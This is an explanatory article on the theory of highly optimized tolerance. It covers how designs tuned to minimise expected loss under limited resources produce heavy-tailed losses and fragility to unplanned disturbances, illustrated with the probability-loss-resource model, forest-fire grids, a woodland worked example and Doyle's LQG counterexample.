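# Highly Optimized Tolerance: Why Systems Tuned by Optimization Fail Rarely and Badly

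## What is highly optimized tolerance?

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why systems that work very well most of the time occasionally fail on a very large scale. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle presented it in a series of papers beginning in 1998. It applies to systems, such as power grids, computer networks, aircraft and living cells, that engineers or natural selection have shaped to perform as well as possible with limited resources in surroundings nobody can fully predict. According to the theory, such a system loses little to the problems it was designed or evolved to handle, but on rare occasions it suffers enormous losses, and it breaks easily when it has a small construction flaw or meets a different kind of problem. The term also refers to the condition the theory describes, as in "HOT system" or "HOT state".

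A busy highway is a familiar example. Lanes, dividers, ramps, traffic laws and drivers who constantly adjust to one another let many cars use the road at once. Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that a truly random traffic system, with none of these, would jam at a small fraction of the density at which highways normally run. A rain shower or a slow truck causes little delay on a highway, but an accident that blocks one lane can stop traffic for miles because the road is carrying so many cars.

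A disturbance is an outside event that can damage a system, such as a spark in a forest, a component fault, a surge in demand, or a crash on the highway. A system's designer assumes, explicitly or not, which disturbances will occur and how often. These assumed probabilities are the planned-for distribution. An unplanned disturbance is one that is missing from this distribution or has too low a probability in it.

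Expected loss is the average loss, with each event's loss weighted by its probability. Suppose a highway has only minor trouble on 99 days in 100, and its drivers lose 1,000 hours in total on each of those days. On the remaining day, a crash closes a lane and they lose 50,000 hours. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 50,000, or 1,490 hours a day. Optimizing here means choosing the design with the smallest expected loss that the available resources allow. In their first papers, Carlson and Doyle instead maximize yield, which is what the system holds before a disturbance minus the average loss. For a system of a given size, the two goals are equivalent.

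The average loss does not show how losses are distributed. Many quantities, such as adult height, roughly follow a bell curve, where a value at least four standard deviations above the mean is about 700 times less common than one at least two above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of an event of at least size l is proportional to l to the power −α, where α is called the tail exponent. If α is 1, events at least ten times as large are a tenth as common, and this holds at every scale. If α is 1/2, they are about a third as common, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Real systems follow a power law over a limited range at most, since a fire, for example, cannot burn more forest than exists. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*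 (2013), a review of the subject, notes that optimization can also produce heavy tails that are not exact power laws, depending on the goal of the optimization.

### Where the theory came from

By the late 1990s researchers had reported power laws in deaths and economic losses from earthquakes, hurricanes and floods, the number of customers affected by power outages, traffic delays, and many measurements of the internet. A popular explanation was that all these systems are near a critical point, a threshold like those physicists study in magnets and boiling liquids. Carlson, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Doyle, at the California Institute of Technology, thought this overlooked the obvious fact that people had designed the power grids and computer networks.

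Carlson and Doyle (1999) set out their alternative at length in *Highly optimized tolerance*, which reached the journal in September 1998. The short paper with the highway example followed in December. It appears to have been published as *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), which came out in March of that year with the further finding that even small amounts of design are enough to produce a HOT state. The subtitle had also changed from "Robustness and Power Laws" to "Robustness and Design". In June, *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) reduced the theory to its simplest mathematical form, the probability-loss-resource (PLR) model, in which a designer divides limited resources among possible events to minimize expected loss.

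Examples from engineering and biology motivated Carlson and Doyle. They argued that systems in both fields gain performance by becoming more densely interconnected, but that the same connections let a small local failure spread to everything else. One of their examples was the electric grid. Its many links, and the relays that cut off faulty sections, protect it against most disturbances, but minor events can still set off cascading failures that cost billions of dollars. They also noted that cells and whole organisms withstand most conditions, yet a change to a single gene can damage them.

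Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, quote an account of the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5. Shortly after the rocket's first launch, software on the main flight computer crashed. Control passed to the backup computer, which had failed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and was not needed in this phase of the flight. A second computer is good protection against a hardware fault, which will rarely hit both machines at once, but it doesn't protect against a bug that both machines share.

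### Four features, and the rival account

Carlson and Doyle name the same four features of a HOT system in each of the early papers:

1. high efficiency and performance, and robustness to the disturbances in the planned-for distribution;
2. hypersensitivity to design flaws and unplanned disturbances;
3. specialized structure, of a sort that chance would almost never produce;
4. power laws in the sizes of events.

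Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. A system can therefore be robust to one set and fragile to another, so the first feature in the list does not contradict the second.

The standard illustration is the forest model. Each square of a grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands at random, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. In the best layouts, trees cover most of the grid, and thin firebreaks, placed according to where sparks are likely, divide them into compact blocks. Almost no random planting would look like this. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next block. Carlson and Doyle emphasize that the model does not represent any specific system and has little to do with real forest management. They use it to show that adding design to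 a very simple system produces all four features.

Water pipes are a physical example. Water can flow through a straight, smooth pipe without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence) of about 100,000. In a rough or winding pipe, turbulence sets in below 1,000, so the smooth pipe delivers far more water for the same pressure. But this advantage depends on microscopic details, and slight roughness of the wall, a vibration or a trace of polymer in the water can destroy it. Carlson and Doyle's rough test, drawn from cases like this one, is that a system is probably HOT if a small rearrangement, or replacing carefully made parts with more random ones, radically changes how it behaves. They also argue that the failures of such systems tend to surprise people because good design makes a system look simple and predictable from outside. The complexity that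 keeps the system predictable is hidden, and even scientifically trained non-specialists underestimate it.

The pipe example involves no power laws. In their December 1998 paper, Carlson and Doyle call the power law "the least consequential" of the four features, even though the paper's subtitle mentions power laws. They reasoned that systems at a critical point have power laws too, so only the other three features can distinguish those systems from highly optimized ones. Alderson and Doyle later went further and argued that a power law by itself implies nothing about the mechanism behind it. Sums of highly variable quantities tend towards power laws much as sums of ordinary ones tend towards the bell curve, so on this view a power law needs no special explanation beyond the high variability.

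The rival account is self-organized criticality (SOC), which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. In a randomly planted forest, the critical point is the density of trees at which scattered clusters first join into one that spans the whole map. At that density, clusters of every size exist and the sizes of fires follow a power law. SOC theorists hold that a system's own dynamics carry it to such a point without design. In a HOT system, power laws come from a deliberate arrangement and appear over a range of densities, including some well above the critical one. Small changes don't alter the statistics of a random forest at its critical point, but in a HOT forest they can let a fire escape its block. Alderson and Doyle call the two views of complexity "profoundly incompatible", though Doyle is a party to the dispute.

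### Two separate claims

Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, describe the outward behavior of HOT systems as "robust yet fragile". The phrase caught on, but it covers two different claims.

Claim A is that an optimized design has heavy-tailed losses even when the distribution it was planned for is exactly right. In Doyle and Carlson's PLR model, the designer knows the probability of every event and makes no mistakes, yet the losses still follow a power law. This happens because a sensible designer puts few resources into protection against improbable events, so the losses are large when one happens. On the highway, the authority could build a spare lane that would stand empty on 99 days in 100. If it decides the lane is not worth the money, and crashes do happen on one day in 100, then it has already counted and accepted the 50,000-hour jam.

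Claim B is that an optimized design is very sensitive to errors in the planned-for distribution and to flaws in the build. If crashes come on ten days in 100, the same road loses an average of 0.90 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 50,000 = 5,900 hours a day, about four times what the authority planned for. Doyle and Carlson discuss such errors only in their closing paragraph, separately from their derivation of the power law. They say that wrong probabilities put resources in the wrong places, and that the danger is greatest for events the designer thought improbable, because those received the least protection. In the worst case, the loss from the error is about as large as the largest event. They also mention disturbances against which the existing resources are useless, such as a new virus or an invasive species.

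The usual summaries make the two claims easy to confuse. Doyle and Carlson write of sensitivity to "unanticipated or rare" disturbances, and Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, describe HOT systems as "fragile to rare perturbations and design flaws". But a rare disturbance belongs under claim A if the designer judged its probability correctly and accepted the risk, and under claim B if the designer underestimated its probability.

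Neither claim implies the other. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout in the forest model has blocks of equal size. Every fire then burns about the same area, so fire sizes have no heavy tail, but a gap in a firebreak still lets fire spread to the neighboring block.

The distinction matters because the problems in claims A and B have different remedies. Better forecasts and stricter inspection help with the problem in claim B but not the one in claim A, where the forecasts are already perfect. There, the only ways to shrink the largest losses are to spend more on protection or to stop treating the average loss as the whole objective. The claims also require different evidence. A long record of loss sizes, from fires or blackouts, can help test claim A, but testing claim B requires changing the disturbances, or introducing a flaw, and seeing how much worse the optimized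 design does than a cruder one. The loss of Ariane 5 came from a flaw, so it illustrates claim B but is not evidence for claim A.

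## Why does optimizing for expected loss produce heavy-tailed losses?

According to claim A, losses are heavy-tailed even when the designer has every probability right. The PLR model shows why with the least machinery.

### The probability-loss-resource model

The designer faces a list of possible events, numbered by i. Event i happens with probability pᵢ. The designer has a total amount R of some protective resource, such as firebreaks, and spends rᵢ of it on event i. If event i happens it causes a loss lᵢ, which is smaller the more the designer has spent on it. The task is to divide up R so that the expected loss, J, is as small as possible:

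minimize J = Σ pᵢ lᵢ, where lᵢ = f(rᵢ) and Σ rᵢ ≤ R.

Doyle and Carlson use a loss function with two constants, c and β:

f(r) = (c/β)(r^(−β) − 1) when β > 0, and f(r) = −c log r when β = 0.

The resource r is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r = 1 removes the loss entirely. The constant c only sets the units of loss, and β sets how quickly losses grow as protection gets thinner. When protection is already thin, halving it roughly doubles the loss if β is 1 and roughly quadruples it if β is 2.

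To find the best division, Doyle and Carlson use Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimizing something under a constraint. The idea behind it is simple. Suppose one more unit of resource would reduce the expected loss by more if the designer spent it on event 1 than on event 2. Then moving a little from event 2 to event 1 would lower J, so the current division cannot be the best one. At the best division, an extra unit must therefore do the same amount of good everywhere. An extra unit spent on event i reduces its loss at the rate c rᵢ^(−(1+β)), and this matters only with probability pᵢ, so

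pᵢ c rᵢ^(−(1+β)) = λ for every i,

where λ is a single number, in effect the price of the resource. Solving for rᵢ, and choosing λ so that the whole budget is in use, gives

rᵢ = R pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/(1+β)).

The resource an event gets is thus proportional to its probability raised to the power 1/(1+β). That power is less than 1 whenever β is positive, so resources fall off more slowly than probabilities do. With β = 1, an event 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth as much protection. That is more protection relative to its probability, but the size of a loss depends on the absolute amount, so the rarer event causes a larger loss.

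### A worked example

Suppose an owner has three strips of woodland, one along a road, one on a hillside and one in a remote valley. One spark will land in the woods, with probability 0.90 in the roadside strip, 0.09 in the hillside strip and 0.01 in the remote strip. Let β = 1, c = 1 and R = 1, so that the loss in a strip is 1/r − 1.

The square roots of the probabilities are about 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.349. Dividing each square root by that sum gives the best shares of the resource.

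| Strip | Probability | Loss under an equal split | Best resource share | Loss at the optimum | Contribution to expected loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 0.90 | 2 | 0.703 | 0.42 | 0.379 |
| Hillside | 0.09 | 2 | 0.222 | 3.50 | 0.315 |
| Remote | 0.01 | 2 | 0.074 | 12.49 | 0.125 |
| Expected loss | | 2 | | | 0.819 |

An equal split gives each strip a third of the resource and a loss of 2 wherever the spark lands. The optimal split cuts the expected loss by almost 60%, to 0.819, but raises the worst possible loss from 2 to about 12.5.

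Under the equal split, an extra unit of resource would reduce the expected loss at a rate of 8.1 in the roadside strip and only 0.09 in the remote one, so the owner can lower the expected loss by moving firebreaks toward the road. At the optimum both rates are about 1.82, and moving resource between the strips no longer helps. Suppose the owner worries about the loss of 12.5 in the remote strip and moves 0.01 of the resource back there. That loss falls to 10.9, but a fire there is so unlikely that this lowers the expected loss by only 0.016. The roadside loss rises by just 0.02, but because it happens nine times out of ten, this raises the expected loss by 0.018, more than the remote strip saves.

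A bigger budget reduces the loss in every strip without changing the pattern. With 40% more resource, the loss plus 1 falls by a factor of 1.4 in every strip, and the losses become about 0.02, 2.21 and 8.63. Doyle and Carlson similarly suggest that better fire prevention might shift the curve of fire sizes without altering its shape.

### What β means, and why data compression has no power law

Geometry often determines β. Doyle and Carlson give the example of a long document that a web designer splits into linked files. Doubling the number of cuts halves the length of each file, so β is 1. In a forest, the resource is the length of the firebreaks and the loss is the area of a patch. Doubling the number of evenly spaced firebreaks in each direction doubles their length but divides the area of each patch by four, so β is 2. In general, β equals d when barriers divide a d-dimensional space.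 But if every file on a website links to every other, β is 1/2, because the number of links grows as the square of the number of files.

The case β = 0 is the data compression problem that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, solved in 1948, and Doyle and Carlson present their model as a generalization of his. An event is the appearance of a symbol in a message, and its loss is the length of its code word, the string of binary digits that stands for it. The limited resource is the supply of possible strings. A receiver can tell where each code word ends as long as no code word is the beginning of another. If one symbol has the code word 0, no other code word can start with 0, so it uses up half of all possible strings. A two-digit code word uses up a quarter, and a code word of l digits uses up 2^(−l). These shares cannot add up to more than 1, a rule known as Kraft's inequality.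 Each share corresponds to r, so l = −log₂ r, which is the β = 0 loss function.

The solution is to give each symbol a share equal to its probability. If four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 do this exactly. Their average length is 1.75 digits, against 2 digits for code words of equal length. Rare symbols get the longest code words, just as the remote strip gets the largest fire, but the lengths do not form a power law. A symbol 1,000 times rarer than another gets a code word only about ten digits longer. Once losses are well above the smallest scale, an event 1,000 times rarer causes a loss about 32 times as large with β = 1, and about 100 times as large with β = 2. Minimizing the average therefore gives the rarest events the largest losses whatever β is, but those losses follow a power law only if β is greater than zero.

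### From rare events to a heavy tail

Rearranging the solution gives the probability of an event in terms of its loss:

pᵢ is proportional to (lᵢ + c/β)^(−(1+1/β)).

This power law relates each event's probability to its loss, and it holds whatever probabilities the designer started with. The distribution of losses also depends on how many events there are of each size. If the events are numerous and closely spaced in size, adding up their probabilities gives a tail exponent α of 1/β. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, warn that this step can fail when there are only a few widely spaced events. The three strips are such a case. The chance of a loss of at least 3.50 is 0.10, and the chance of a loss of at least 12.49 is 0.01. Between these points, the loss plus 1 triples while the chance falls tenfold, which corresponds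 to an exponent of about 2 instead of the predicted 1/β = 1. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records look smoother because they pool events from many separate systems, which fills in the gaps between sizes.

The probabilities also have to differ. If all three strips were equally likely to catch fire, the best division would be equal, and every loss would be 2. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* adds that there is also no heavy tail when disturbances strike only within a small part of the system. So a heavy tail requires disturbances that are common in some places and rare, but still possible, in others, because optimization turns those differences in probability into differences in the size of losses.

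### The forest model

In the PLR model, the designer assigns amounts of protection. The forest model shows the same trade-off on a map, where the only decision is which squares to plant. Carlson and Doyle used a 32 × 32 grid. One spark lands on the grid, and fire spreads only between squares that share a side. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards.

With random planting, the only choice is how many trees to plant. At low densities the clusters are small, so nearly every extra tree adds to the yield. Near the critical density, which is about 0.59 on a very large grid, one cluster grows to span the grid. Above that density, the chance that the spark hits this cluster is roughly the cluster's share of the grid, and the fire burns that same share, so the average loss is roughly the share squared. A completely planted grid always burns down, so its yield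 is zero. The best random forest therefore has a density close to the critical one. In Carlson and Doyle's example, it had trees on 55% of the squares and a yield of 0.49.

A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle made sparks most likely in the upper left corner, with the probability falling away from there like the tail of a bell curve. By their formula, a spark is more than a billion billion times less likely in the opposite corner. They chose this shape to show that power laws can arise even when the distribution of sparks is nothing like a power law.

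They first allowed only straight horizontal and vertical firebreaks and searched for the best number and placement, which gave a density of 0.85 and a yield of 0.75. They then tried a method that loosely resembles evolution. It starts with an empty grid and plants one tree at a time, always in the square where a tree raises the expected yield most. At each step the computer compares only the empty squares, about 70 of them by the time the forest is 93% planted, so it checks a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. Even so, the yield rose above 0.9. Nothing special happens as the forest passes through the critical density.

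Firebreaks appear without being programmed in, because planting a tree that joins two separate blocks can lose more trees than it adds. The new tree adds one tree to the forest, but it also lets a spark in either block burn both. This raises the average loss by about P₁n₂ + P₂n₁, where P₁ and P₂ are the chances of a spark in each block and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trees in them. Suppose each block has 100 trees. If the chance of a spark in each is 0.001, joining them raises the average loss by 0.2 trees, and the new tree is worth planting. If the chance is 0.02, the average loss rises by 4 trees, and the square is better left empty. So blocks merge freely where sparks are rare and stay small where sparks are common. The yield peaks when planting a tree in any remaining empty square would raise the average loss by more than one tree. At that point the firebreaks form a pattern of cells,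 and the fire sizes have a power-law tail.

How much freedom the designer has also matters. In *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle built a series of forest models that differ in how many features the designer can adjust. When the designer can adjust only the overall density, the best choice is the critical density. As the number of adjustable features grows, the best layouts develop finer and finer cells. A random forest at its critical point can therefore be seen as the best result of design with a single adjustable feature.

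The forest model's heavy tail depends on protection being scarce. Empty squares are the model's only form of protection, and a very large grid needs to leave only a small share of its land empty. On a grid of 10,000 × 10,000 squares, for example, firebreaks one square wide every 100 squares in both directions take up about 2% of the land and keep any fire from burning more than about 0.01% of it. The yield is then about 98% wherever the sparks land, so nobody needs to know the spark probabilities, and every fire is the same tiny size. Manning and colleagues call this a pathology of the model and point out that real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain. The PLR model makes protection scarce by fixing the budget R.

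### Why a bell curve of sparks still gives a power law

In the forest model, sparks with a thin-tailed, bell-shaped distribution lead to fires whose sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution. Newman, Girvan and Farmer solved a continuous version of the model that explains why. The forest has a total area of 1, firebreaks cost a fixed amount per unit length, and patch size can vary smoothly from place to place.

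Consider a place where the spark probability per unit area is p, in a patch of area s. A fire there costs s, so the average cost per unit of land is p × s. Smaller patches need more firebreak. The perimeter of a patch grows as the square root of its area, so the length of firebreak per unit of land is proportional to 1/√s. The best patch size balances the two costs, and it is proportional to p^(−2/3). In d dimensions the rule is

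s is proportional to p^(−d/(d+1)).

This is the PLR solution again with β = d. In a two-dimensional forest, patches are 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

If sparks follow a circular bell curve, the contour lines where the spark probability has fallen to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of its value at the center lie about 2.15, 3.03 and 3.72 standard deviations out. The lines get closer together but also longer, and these effects cancel, so each ring of land between neighboring lines has the same area. The spark lands inside the innermost line with probability 0.90, in the next ring with probability 0.09, and farther out with probability 0.01. These are also the probabilities of the three strips of woodland.

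Each step outward to the next line divides the chance of a spark landing beyond the line by ten and multiplies the best patch size by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. If this continues, the chance of a fire of at least size s is proportional to s^(−3/2), which is a power law. The bell curve makes distant sparks extremely rare, so the designer lets distant patches grow by a fixed factor each time the probability drops by a fixed factor.

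In d dimensions the exponent is 1 + 1/d. Newman, Girvan and Farmer checked this with the tree-by-tree method on a line of 10,000 sites and on a 128 × 128 grid, and the slopes agreed well with the formula. The law is exact only for certain spark distributions, including the two-dimensional bell curve. Many others whose tails fall off roughly exponentially give the same exponent with a slowly varying correction. If the spark distribution has a power-law tail, the fire sizes do too, but their exponent then depends on the spark distribution. The exponent of 1 + 1/d differs from the PLR model's 1/d because treating patch size as smoothly varying works only where firebreaks are close together.

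### What the result depends on

All of these derivations assume risk neutrality, which means that the designer counts a loss in proportion to its size. In the example, a fire of 12.49 counts as about 30 times as bad as a fire of 0.42. An owner who would be bankrupted by a loss of 10 would give the larger fire more weight than that. Newman, Girvan and Farmer stress that the power law needs this assumption, and that a designer who gives large losses extra weight will choose a layout with a shorter tail. Manning and colleagues similarly point out that a heavy penalty on events above some size would move resources toward rare events, which would lead to more small events and a higher average loss.

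The PLR model also assumes that events are independent and that allocating resources to protection does not change their probabilities. Doyle and Carlson call these their strongest assumptions. Both hold in data compression but are less reliable elsewhere. Splitting a document into more files may change which parts people read, and a road that serves as a firebreak may also bring in campers who start fires. Doyle and Carlson mention numerical work on websites in which the probabilities do depend on the design, and say its results are qualitatively similar to the simple model's, with β between 1/2 and 1.

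The budget constraint also assumes that the designer commits each unit of resource to one event in advance. Firebreaks work that way, since one by the road does nothing for the remote valley. A fire crew that could reach any of the three strips in time would protect the remote strip as well as the roadside one, and the size of a fire would no longer depend so closely on how likely it was. How strongly the result applies to a real system therefore depends partly on how much of its protection can move.

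Finally, the relation between losses and resources has to follow roughly the same power law over a wide range of sizes. Doyle and Carlson say that their model suits cases where a single relation holds in fairly uniform surroundings. If the relation changes with scale, because small fires go out by themselves or large ones jump over firebreaks, the tail will depart from a single power law. Manning and colleagues note that HOT gives no reason to expect small events to follow the same power law as large ones, and analyze a one-dimensional model in which the exponent is 2 for small events and 1 for large ones. In that model, the designer still leaves the largest losses where disturbances are least likely.

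## Why do optimized designs break under disturbances nobody planned for?

Claim B covers two weaknesses, wrong probabilities and flaws in the build. For wrong probabilities, the PLR model gives the cost in one line. Let p̂ᵢ be the probability the designer assumed for event i, and pᵢ the true one. The designer has already committed the resources, so the losses lᵢ are fixed. The plan promised an average loss of Σ p̂ᵢ lᵢ, but the actual average is Σ pᵢ lᵢ, so

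realized loss − planned loss = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) lᵢ.

This holds for any division of resources, optimized or not. If every event causes the same loss, the errors cancel, because the estimated and true probabilities each add up to 1. Errors matter only when losses differ, and optimization gives the largest losses lᵢ to the events with the smallest estimated probabilities p̂ᵢ. The mistake that raises expected loss most is therefore to underestimate the probability of an event the designer already thought rare.

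### The three strips with the wrong probabilities

In the woodland example, under the best split of the firebreaks, a spark causes a loss of 0.42 by the road, 3.50 on the hillside and 12.49 in the remote valley. If the true chance of a spark is one percentage point lower by the road, at 0.89, and one point higher in the valley, at 0.02, the expected loss rises by 0.01 × (12.49 − 0.42), which is about 0.12, or 15%. If the owner has swapped the chances for the road and the valley, the expected loss is 11.56, which is 14 times what the owner planned for and almost six times the loss under an equal split.

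| True probabilities (road, hillside, valley) | Split tuned to 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | Equal split | Best split for the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 0.80, 0.09, 0.11 | 2.03 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 11.56 | 2 | 0.82 |

As the last column shows, even an owner who knew the true probabilities would lose 0.92 when one point moves. Most of the rise in loss comes from sparks becoming harder to predict, and only 0.02 comes from having firebreaks in the wrong places. Small planning errors generally add little, because moving a little resource away from the best division hardly changes the average loss. The tuned split loses less than the equal one until about ten points have moved, when a fire in the valley is 11 times as likely as the owner assumed. The PLR model therefore supports the claim that large errors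 about rare events ruin an optimized design, but not the claim that any small error does.

An unexpected change in where sparks land can also raise the expected loss far more than it can lower it. At best, every spark lands by the road and the expected loss falls by 0.40. At worst, every spark lands in the valley and it rises by 11.67. This is why Doyle and Carlson say the maximum loss from such errors is about the size of the largest event.

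Large errors about rare events are easy to make. Suppose the owner estimates the probabilities from a record of 100 past fires. If the true chance of a valley fire is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the record contains none. An owner who took that record literally would cut no firebreaks in the valley, and the next valley fire would burn the whole strip. An owner whose record contained three valley fires, and who planned for a probability of 0.03, would lose only about 5% more than necessary.

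### Moving the sparks and leaving a gap

The forest model allows the same test on a map. Carlson and Doyle report that if a grid tuned to a bell-shaped distribution of sparks is hit by sparks that land uniformly, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size. Normally, large fires are the rare ones. The reason for the reversal is that a uniform spark hits each block with a probability equal to the block's share of the land, so a block ten times as large burns ten times as often. The designer had allowed the largest blocks only in places where sparks almost never landed. (The proportionality applies block by block. If small blocks greatly outnumber large ones, the total number of small fires can still be high.)

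Newman, Girvan and Farmer's rule for patch sizes gives a rough estimate of the damage from unplanned sparks. If the contour lines of a circular bell curve of spark probability divide a forest into three equal areas, each with patches of a single size, the best patch sizes are in the ratio 1 to 4.6 to 21.5. Taking the smallest patch as one unit of area, the average fire burns about 1.5 units when sparks follow the bell curve as planned. When sparks are equally likely everywhere, it burns about 9.1 units, six times as much, and the share of fires that burn one of the largest patches rises from less than one in 100 to one in three.

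On average, it makes no difference where the sparks land in a randomly planted grid, because every square is statistically like every other.

The other test is a stray tree in a firebreak, a flaw that matters in a tuned grid but not in a random one. Such flaws need not be rare. If all 70 or so empty squares in Carlson and Doyle's 93% planted grid belong to firebreaks, and each has a 1% chance of growing a stray tree, the chance of at least one gap in the firebreaks is about 50%.

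A single stray tree in a firebreak can join at most four blocks of forest, because each square has four neighbors. A flaw is much worse when it is present everywhere, like the one in the software that both computers on Ariane 5 shared.

Designers can protect against gaps, or against several sparks at once, by giving up some yield, which Carlson and Doyle say engineers commonly do. They show a less densely planted grid in which the region with the most sparks is a checkerboard of single trees. A stray tree there connects at most four others, so a fire burns at most five trees instead of one.

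### Environments that keep changing

According to Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), the sensitivity to changed spark probabilities does not depend on the form of the distribution that a design adapted to, so it does not require a bell curve, which makes distant sparks extremely rare. Their paper, *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, models evolution with competing forest grids that change by mutation and selection. A grid's fitness is the number of trees left after a spark burns the cluster it hits. Fit grids must balance dense planting against the loss of trees, and they develop a pattern of cells. A uniform distribution has to be an exception, at least in the idealized case where all the blocks are the same size, because then a fire burns the same number of trees wherever it starts.

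Evolution can also adapt a population to new conditions, and an owner can recut firebreaks, so the damage depends on how long a design stays out of date. In the woodland example, suppose the road and the valley sometimes swap probabilities. A split that is right 89% of the time and reversed 11% of the time has about the same average loss as the equal split, 2. So if the swap happens once in every hundred fires, the owner has about 11 fires to notice it and move the firebreaks before the equal split would have been the better choice. Noticing should be quick, since nine fires in ten would now be in the valley. But the first of them would already have caused a loss of 12.49, and the calculation leaves out the expense of recutting.

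### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Doyle had found a similar fragility in control engineering 20 years before the first HOT papers. Feedback means measuring what a system is doing and adjusting its input in response, as a driver does when correcting the steering. Alderson and Doyle explain that feedback lets engineers combine powerful but imprecise actuators, the parts that move things, with accurate sensors to make a system much more dependable than its parts. They also call automated control the main source of "robust yet fragile" behavior in complex systems, because a control system that keeps things steady in normal conditions can cause extreme trouble if it fails or someone hijacks it.

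Feedback can fail even when every part works. If a car responds more sharply to the wheel than the driver expects, each correction overshoots, the next one has to be bigger, and the car swerves more and more widely. A stability margin measures how far the real system can differ from the designer's model before this happens. One stability margin, the gain margin, is the range of factors by which the real effect of the control can be stronger or weaker than in the model.

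The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller, assumes that the system is linear and that the controller can measure the system's full state. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Its guaranteed margin is generous, since the system stays stable as long as the control is more than half as strong as the model assumes.

Real controllers rarely measure everything. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator is the optimal controller for incomplete measurements with noise that follows a bell curve. It estimates the system's state with a filter that combines the measurements with a model, then acts as if the estimate were exact. In the 1970s, design studies for the F-8C aircraft and the Trident submarine exposed weaknesses in LQG controllers, but nobody had settled whether these controllers had any guaranteed margin. *Guaranteed margins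 for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that they have none.

The counterexample has only two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

Without control, both variables grow without limit. The controller sets u, which acts on x₂, and x₂ drives x₁. The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. The random disturbance w affects both variables. The true strength of the control is m, which the designer assumes is 1.

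The designer also sets q, the weight on deviations compared with control effort, and σ, the strength of the disturbance compared with the measurement noise. The optimal controller then depends on f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Under Doyle's stability conditions, the system is unstable whenever m is greater than 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so a control more than 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than the designer assumed makes the system unstable. As q and σ increase, the stable range shrinks towards m = 1. Whatever q and σ are, f and d are at least 4, so the system is always unstable when m exceeds 1.0625.

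The fragility comes from the filter, which contains a model in which m is exactly 1. When the real m differs, the filter's estimates are wrong, and the controller still acts on them. Doyle also noted that control engineers often tried to make a design less sensitive by reducing the weight on control effort or assuming a stronger disturbance. In his example, both changes make the margins worse.

Claim B holds here without claim A. In a linear system with bell-curve noise, the deviations also follow a bell curve, so they have no heavy tail as long as the model is right. In the PLR model, the loss from an error cannot be much greater than the loss from the largest event. Here the loss has no such limit, because once m leaves the stable range, the deviations keep growing until something breaks or the control reaches its physical limits.

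Doyle's result shows only that LQG design doesn't guarantee good margins. Many LQG controllers have them, and Doyle advised testing each one. His example is somewhat special because the same disturbance enters both variables. If the designer instead assumes that it enters only x₂, and makes σ enormous, the controller's margins become almost as good as those of the linear-quadratic regulator. Doyle suggested a remedy of this kind, adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, but the filter is then no longer optimal for the noise the designer actually expects.

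### Worse than which baseline?

Every design does worse at things it was not built for, as a raincoat does in a heatwave, so a decline from planned conditions to unplanned ones does not show much. Alderson and Doyle are open to part of this argument. They write that calling a whole system robust or fragile, without saying which property and which disturbances, can only mean that its tradeoffs "are handled well or poorly". To support claim B, the optimized design must also do worse than some less optimized design under the same unplanned disturbance.

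Carlson and Doyle compare the tuned forest with a random one, but the comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. A random forest does about equally well wherever sparks land, but when trees fill 93% of the grid, nearly all of them form one cluster. Almost any spark then burns nearly everything, and the average yield is about 0.07. With uniform sparks, the average loss in any forest is the sum of the squares of its blocks' shares of the grid. That sum can't exceed the square of the total share holding trees, which is about what the random forest loses. A tuned forest therefore still beats a random forest of equal density when sparks fall uniformly instead of in the pattern it was tuned for.

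The tuned forest would probably also beat the best random forest, which has trees on 55% of its squares and a yield of 0.49. To do worse, a tuned forest with trees on 93% of its squares would need an average loss above 0.44, which is possible only if one block covers nearly half the grid. The tuned forest may lose more trees than the random one and still have more left.

Comparing the tuned design with one that spreads the same amount of protection evenly supports the theory. In the woodland example with reversed probabilities, the equal split loses 2 and the tuned split loses 11.56. In the forest with three areas, equal patches made with the same total length of firebreak would lose about 3.2 units in every fire. That is twice the tuned forest's average loss under the planned sparks, but only about a third of its average under uniform ones. The two designs differ only in their tuning, so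 the tuning causes the extra loss. But this happens only when the error in the planned probabilities is large. When one percentage point of probability moves in the woodland example, the tuned split still loses less than half as much as the equal one.

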